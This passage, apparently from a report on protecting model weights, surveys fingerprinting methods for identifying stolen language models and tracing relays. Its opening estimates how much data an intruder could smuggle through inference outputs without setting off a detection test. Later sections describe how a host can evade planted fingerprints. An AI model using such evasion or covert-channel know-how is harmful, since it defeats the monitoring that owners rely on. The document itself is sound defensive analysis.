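In practice the accomplice receives only the responses to their own requests, which somebody has to pay for. RAND's upper estimate of the cost of running such a model is half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens would cost $1.3 billion, more than the budget of RAND's most capable class of attacker. With no verification and 16 bits in every token, the same theft would cost $2.5 million. Stolen API keys would shift the bill to someone else, but at this volume the victims would probably notice. The rate can exceed 0.03 bits per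 token, however. On OLMoE, the test missed 98 per cent of attacks at 0.046 bits per token, which would cut the time and cost by about a third.

In one trial on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could have sent about 2,100 bits in 250 responses without setting off the alarm, enough for eight encryption keys. An accomplice would pay about four cents per key. An attacker could copy an encrypted backup of the weights, as Rinberg and colleagues describe, from a system with looser outbound limits, and send only the decryption key through the closely watched inference server.

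Outbound limits and replay verification therefore can't protect the decryption key, so the provider has to keep it from the intruder in other ways. The program in the protected area needs the data key only while it loads the weights, so it could erase the key from memory afterwards. The provider can also encrypt each backup with a different key from the one it releases to inference servers, so that a key leaked from a server doesn't decrypt them.

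## Identifying a stolen model served elsewhere

A thief who has both the encrypted weights and the key can run the model on servers the owner cannot monitor. The owner can then only examine services that other people run and try to work out whether any of them uses its model. To do this, it needs a model fingerprint, a property that identifies a copy of the model. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and the owner can plant others.

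The strength of the evidence depends on how much access the owner has to the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the owner has full access to its own model but may only be able to query the suspect model through a cloud service that returns text, with or without token probabilities. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), methods that use the weights are much more reliable than methods that use only outputs, because outputs vary from run to run.

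### Comparing two sets of weights

An investigator can get the suspect's weights if the thief publishes them, or perhaps if a court orders their disclosure.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights. Training starts from random weights, so unit 5 in one model has no more in common with unit 5 in an unrelated model than with unit 900. Further training changes the units' weights but not their positions. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the paired units are in the same order in both models.

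If a layer has ten units and the models are unrelated, all 3,628,800 possible orders are equally likely, so the chance that every unit pairs with its counterpart is about 1 in 3.6 million. The actual test measures how close the pairing is to the original order, so it still works when a few units are mismatched. It gives an exact p-value, the probability that independently trained models would line up at least this well.

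Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The p-value relies on assumptions about how the owner trained its own model but none about the suspect, so the owner doesn't have to trust anything the suspect says.

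A thief can defeat this test by reordering the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Another test from Zhu and colleagues first aligns the units by how they respond to inputs. It gives no exact p-value, but its scores behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for every related pair they tried, including models in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also worked on Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta made by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and matched each layer of the smaller model to the layers it came from in the larger one.

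Two models can also be related because both were built on the same public model. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2-70B. If another company had also built on Llama 2, its model would look related to Mistral's. The owner therefore also has to compare the suspect model with any public ancestor, and show that the suspect model shares something with the owner's model that the ancestor lacks.

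Simpler methods reduce each layer to a single number. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measure how widely the attention weights in each layer are spread. They allege, based on the pattern across layers, that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that this method's scores for unrelated models overlapped with its scores for different-sized models from one developer's series. A high score alone therefore seems too weak to support such an allegation.

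Chen and colleagues calculate the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a matrix, then compare how this number varies from layer to layer in two models. On more than 110 pairs of models, their method distinguished unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a common base more clearly than earlier methods. This could help a developer that publishes a small model but keeps a larger one from the same series secret, because a suspect model built on the public one may be legal.

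### Testing the output probabilities

If the suspect service returns token probabilities, the owner can check them for a geometric pattern left by the model's last steps. Just before the final layer, most language models rescale their internal values to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipse to identify which model produced an output.

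In a simplified example, a model has two internal values whose squares always add up to 1. Its final layer multiplies the first value by 3 and the second by 2, so internal values of 0.6 and 0.8 produce outputs of 1.8 and 1.6. To test an output, the owner divides by 3 and 2 and checks whether the squares of the results add up to 1, as 0.36 and 0.64 do. Another model might multiply by 2 and 3, so the same internal values would produce 1.2 and 2.4. Dividing these by 3 and 2 gives 0.4 and 1.2, whose squares add up to 1.6, so the output came from a different model.

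Finlayson and colleagues tested Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it. A single generated token is enough to identify the model if the investigator has the probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

To fake the signature, an outsider would first have to map the ellipse by querying the model. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that those queries would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They roughly extrapolate that fitting the ellipse to the answers would then take thousands of years for a model of that size.

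The ellipse signature is hard to forge, but changing the model's parameters or outputs can erase it. It depends only on the last layers, so further training that leaves those layers unchanged should preserve it, though an owner can't rely on a thief to leave them unchanged. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes a newer signature, based on how a model ranks tokens, that is even harder to forge. Any change to the weights alters this newer signature completely.

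The suspect can also choose not to return probabilities. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that returned them in 2025, and only for a handful of models. These tests will mostly catch a thief who serves an unmodified copy through an API that returns probabilities.

### Secret prompts with planted answers

An owner that expects to see only a suspect model's text output can prepare before any theft by training its own model to give unusual answers to secret prompts. Other models must seldom give these answers, but absurd answers damage the model more and are more easily forgotten. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) look for answers that are sensible but uncommon.

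Suppose a secret prompt ends with "The contract", and the model's most likely next words are "ends" (50 per cent), "expires" (32), "terminates" (6), "lapses" (4) and "covers" (3). The owner skips words from the top of this list until their probabilities total at least 80 per cent, which removes "ends" and "expires". The owner then picks at random from the next three and trains the model to answer with that word, say "lapses".

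Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality. An owner needs a large stock because each test may reveal its prompts to the suspect, who can then block them. At 20 prompts a test, this stock would last 1,228 tests.

Many of the planted answers survive ordinary changes to the model:

| Change to the fingerprinted model | Pairs planted | Answers that survived |
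|---|---|---|
| Further training on a standard set of instructions | 1,024 | 77% |
| The same | 8,192 | Over 60% |
| Merging in equal parts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 61% |
| Merging in which the fingerprinted model contributes only 20% | 1,024 | About 10% |
| Extra instructions added to every prompt | 1,024 | 55%, or 98.5% if the owner had trained for this |

A developer can also use the pairs to trace a leak by giving each cloud partner a version with a different set. A stolen copy's answers then indicate which partner's version leaked. Thieves with several versions could compare them and avoid answering questions on which the versions disagree, so Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to a random subset of versions. In simulations with 2,048 versions and three colluding hosts, they nearly always identified at least one of the three hosts, using about 500 pairs per version.

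### How many matches are enough

Suppose the owner sends 20 secret prompts to a service, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the planted answer to each. The probability of each number of chance matches is:

- none: 0.99²⁰ = 81.8%
- one: 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ = 16.5%
- two: 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ = 1.6%

An unrelated model has a 99.9 per cent chance of producing two matches or fewer, so about one in 1,000 will produce three or more by chance. That error rate is low for a single suspect, but an owner who tests 1,000 unrelated services should expect about one false accusation, and has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. Requiring four matches cuts the rate to about 1 in 23,500. The owner can also retest any flagged service with 20 new prompts. Even with the three-match threshold, an unrelated model would be flagged in both rounds about once in a million times, if its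 matches are independent.

The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Nasery and colleagues found that most other models gave a planted answer with probability well below 10 per cent on most prompts. Because the owner picks each answer at random from three candidates, they can guarantee only that the probability is at most one in three. The next table shows the effect of those rates, and how many true copies the owner would catch if each planted answer had a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

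| Chance match on each prompt | Unrelated models with three or more matches out of 20 | Matches needed for a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 or less | True copies caught at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 3 | Nearly all |
| 10% | 32% | 8 | 98% |
| 33% | 98% | 14 | 25% |

More prompts solve the problem in the last row. Nasery and colleagues prove that with *M* prompts, *k* candidate answers for each and a threshold of *m* matches,

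false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)² / *M*)

With 200 prompts and three candidates, a threshold of 93 keeps the rate below 1 in 1,000. A copy that retained 60 per cent of its planted answers would give about 120 matches, so the owner would hardly ever miss it.

### Comparing ordinary answers

An owner that planted no marker in its model can compare the suspect's ordinary text with its own model's. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers to each prompt from both models and count the positions at which each pair of answers agrees. If two answers from the same model agree at 60 per cent of positions on average, and answers from different models at 40 per cent, the distance between the models is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To test whether chance could explain such a distance, the investigator can shuffle the answers between the two models many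 times and recalculate it each time.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77 per cent for compressed or watermarked models, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It told different models apart every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four.

Gao and colleagues designed the test to show that two models differ, which limits its use for identifying stolen copies. A stolen copy will often test as different from the original after a little further training. The test detected such training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024 as different from Meta's originals. One of these, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A model may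 therefore be a stolen copy even if the test finds a large difference, but a small difference is a reason to investigate further.

Other researchers search for odd prompts that draw a distinctive answer from one model, without training the model to give it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes a public case that relied on broadly similar behavioural evidence. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew it in 2024 after outsiders used its responses to identify it as an uncredited derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

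### When the host tries to hide the model

The survival rates above come from changes that someone might make for ordinary reasons. In the same paper, Nasery and colleagues tested ten text-based schemes against a host that has the weights, knows how the scheme works and wants to evade it, but doesn't know the secret prompts. The evasion rate is the share of fingerprint prompts that no longer give the expected result:

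| Scheme | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Eight schemes, including the planted answers described above | 100% |
| EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels | 94% |
| A watermark that appears only in answers on certain subjects | 65% |

Evasion usually lowered the model's score on four standard benchmarks by less than 10 per cent, and for the three schemes that rely on strange-looking prompts it had almost no effect on the score. Some schemes did slightly better when the verifier accepted looser matches; the evasion rate for FPEdit, for example, fell to about 90 per cent. Nasery led the work on both the planted answers and the attack that defeated them, which makes the negative result more convincing.

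A thief may still be detected if the evasion rate is below 100 per cent. If 94 per cent of the planted answers disappear, an owner who sends 200 prompts can still expect 12 matches, compared with two from an unrelated model at a 1 per cent chance rate. If all the planted answers disappear, sending more prompts does not help.

The tests used models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters with 16 or 128 planted pairs. They didn't cover reasoning models, agents or fingerprints in the weights. Zhu and colleagues' alignment test held up against the alterations they tried, so an owner facing a capable thief has good reason to seek access to the suspect model's weights and to treat text-based matches as grounds for requesting it.

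### Four explanations of a match

A reliable match shows a connection with the owner's model, but that alone is not evidence of theft. The suspect service may be running copied weights, or it may have a licence, directly or through a cloud partner. It may have trained its own model on the original's answers, as in a distillation campaign. It may also be a relay that forwards prompts to the genuine API and has no copy of the model.

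| Explanation | Comparison of weights | Planted prompts | Logs during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Related | Match, unless the host hides them | No trace of the prompts |
| Licensed deployment | Related | Match | The prompts may appear in the partner's logs |
| Model trained on the answers | Independent | Rarely match | No trace of the prompts |
| Relay service | The relay has no weights to compare | Match | The prompts appear, with the account that sent them |

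To rule out a licensed deployment, the owner has to check its own contracts and ask its partners about theirs, since a partner may have customers the owner doesn't know about.

Comparing weights cleanly separates copying from distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random initial weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent even if it learned everything from the original's answers. Planted prompts separate the two fairly well, because a distiller is unlikely to have sent the owner's secret prompts by chance. Watermarks do not separate them, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark, as research cited by Nasery and colleagues found.

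If the suspect model is a public model further trained on answers from the owner's model, its weights will look related to the public model's and independent of the owner's. In that case nobody has stolen the owner's weights, though the owner may still have a complaint that its terms of service were broken.

### Tracing a relay

A relay would pass every output test described here, because its outputs come from the owner's model. That includes the ellipse test, if the relay passes on the probabilities. The owner can check for a relay by sending the suspect service a prompt that nobody else would write and searching its own logs for that prompt, much as Dragos traced leaks with decoy links.

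1. The owner writes an ordinary request that contains a unique detail, such as a question about an invented contract with a random reference number.
2. It arranges for a search of every system that legitimately serves the model, including those of cloud partners and resellers.
3. It sends a similar prompt through each of these routes and confirms that the search finds it.
4. It sends the unique prompt to the suspect and records the time and the answer.
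5. Everyone searches for the reference number.

If the number appears in the log, the case is one of unauthorised access. The log also records which account or key was used, so the owner can close the account or warn the customer whose key the relay is using.

The search can miss a relay for several reasons. Some customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their prompts, so the owner and its partners may need to look for the number as requests arrive and record only the matches. A relay might translate or shorten the prompt, which is why a reference number works better than a distinctive sentence. It might also forward only some of its traffic. If it forwards one request in ten, there is a 4 per cent chance that none of 30 unique prompts will reach the genuine API, and a 0.5 per cent chance that none of 50 will.

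A service can run one model and forward some requests to another, as Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing, so finding the number doesn't prove that the suspect has no copy. The owner should therefore also search the logs for the secret prompts that produced the matches. If a prompt produced the planted answer but isn't in any log, forwarding is unlikely to explain that match.

Relays also substitute cheaper models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service claimed to offer GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but its answers to maths and science questions differed detectably from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing such a test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A relay that switches between models could match the owner's model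 in one test but not the next, so the owner should repeat the fingerprint test and the log search together.

### Persuading a court or another laboratory

Rules of evidence differ between countries, but a judge or a rival laboratory would have similar doubts about a company that tests a competitor with secret prompts it chose itself.

Others may suspect that the company chose its prompts after seeing the answers. To address this, it can deposit a hash of its prompts, expected answers and threshold with a neutral party before the test, and reveal the originals afterwards. Ideally, it would make the deposit before the suspected theft, which would also show that the fingerprint was already in the model. Nasery and colleagues also suggest using a hash of each prompt and a secret key to determine the planted answer. They argue that this makes a false claim of ownership computationally infeasible,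 but that depends on the number of prompts and candidate answers. With 20 prompts and three candidate answers for each, a dishonest company that could choose its key afterwards would need about 3.5 billion attempts on average to find one that fits. A modern computer could do this easily, but the search would be infeasible with 100 prompts.

The owner could also fabricate the responses it presents as evidence. An outsider would find the ellipse hard to forge, but the owner has the model and can produce genuine signatures itself. A neutral expert should therefore send the queries and keep the raw responses. Finlayson and colleagues propose that providers share their ellipse with a trusted third party, who could then check outputs without having the full model.

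The expert should run the same prompts on the owner's model and on many unrelated models to measure, rather than assume, how likely a match is. The company should disclose how many services it tested, because three matches out of 20 from the only service tested are much stronger evidence than the same result from the best match among 1,000 services. Another laboratory should be able to repeat the finding with new prompts. The log searches should come with the control prompts that show the searches work.

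The strongest evidence would be a comparison of the two models' weights by an expert bound to keep both confidential. Before allowing it, a court might reasonably ask for text-based matches and a negative log search, because the comparison exposes the suspect's most valuable secret.

### Copies that nobody outside can query

All of these tests require either access to the suspect model's weights or a way to send it prompts. Outsiders have neither when a government or company runs a stolen model only for its own staff. The staff can use the copy for years to write software or plan operations without it ever receiving a secret prompt. The government or company can also train a new model on the copy's answers and publish the new model, whose weights would count as independent of the original.

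Text from a private copy may still become public. The owner might recognise that text without querying the copy if it had trained a watermark into the weights. But any customer of the genuine API could have produced text with the same watermark, so the watermark would identify the model but not whose computer it ran on.
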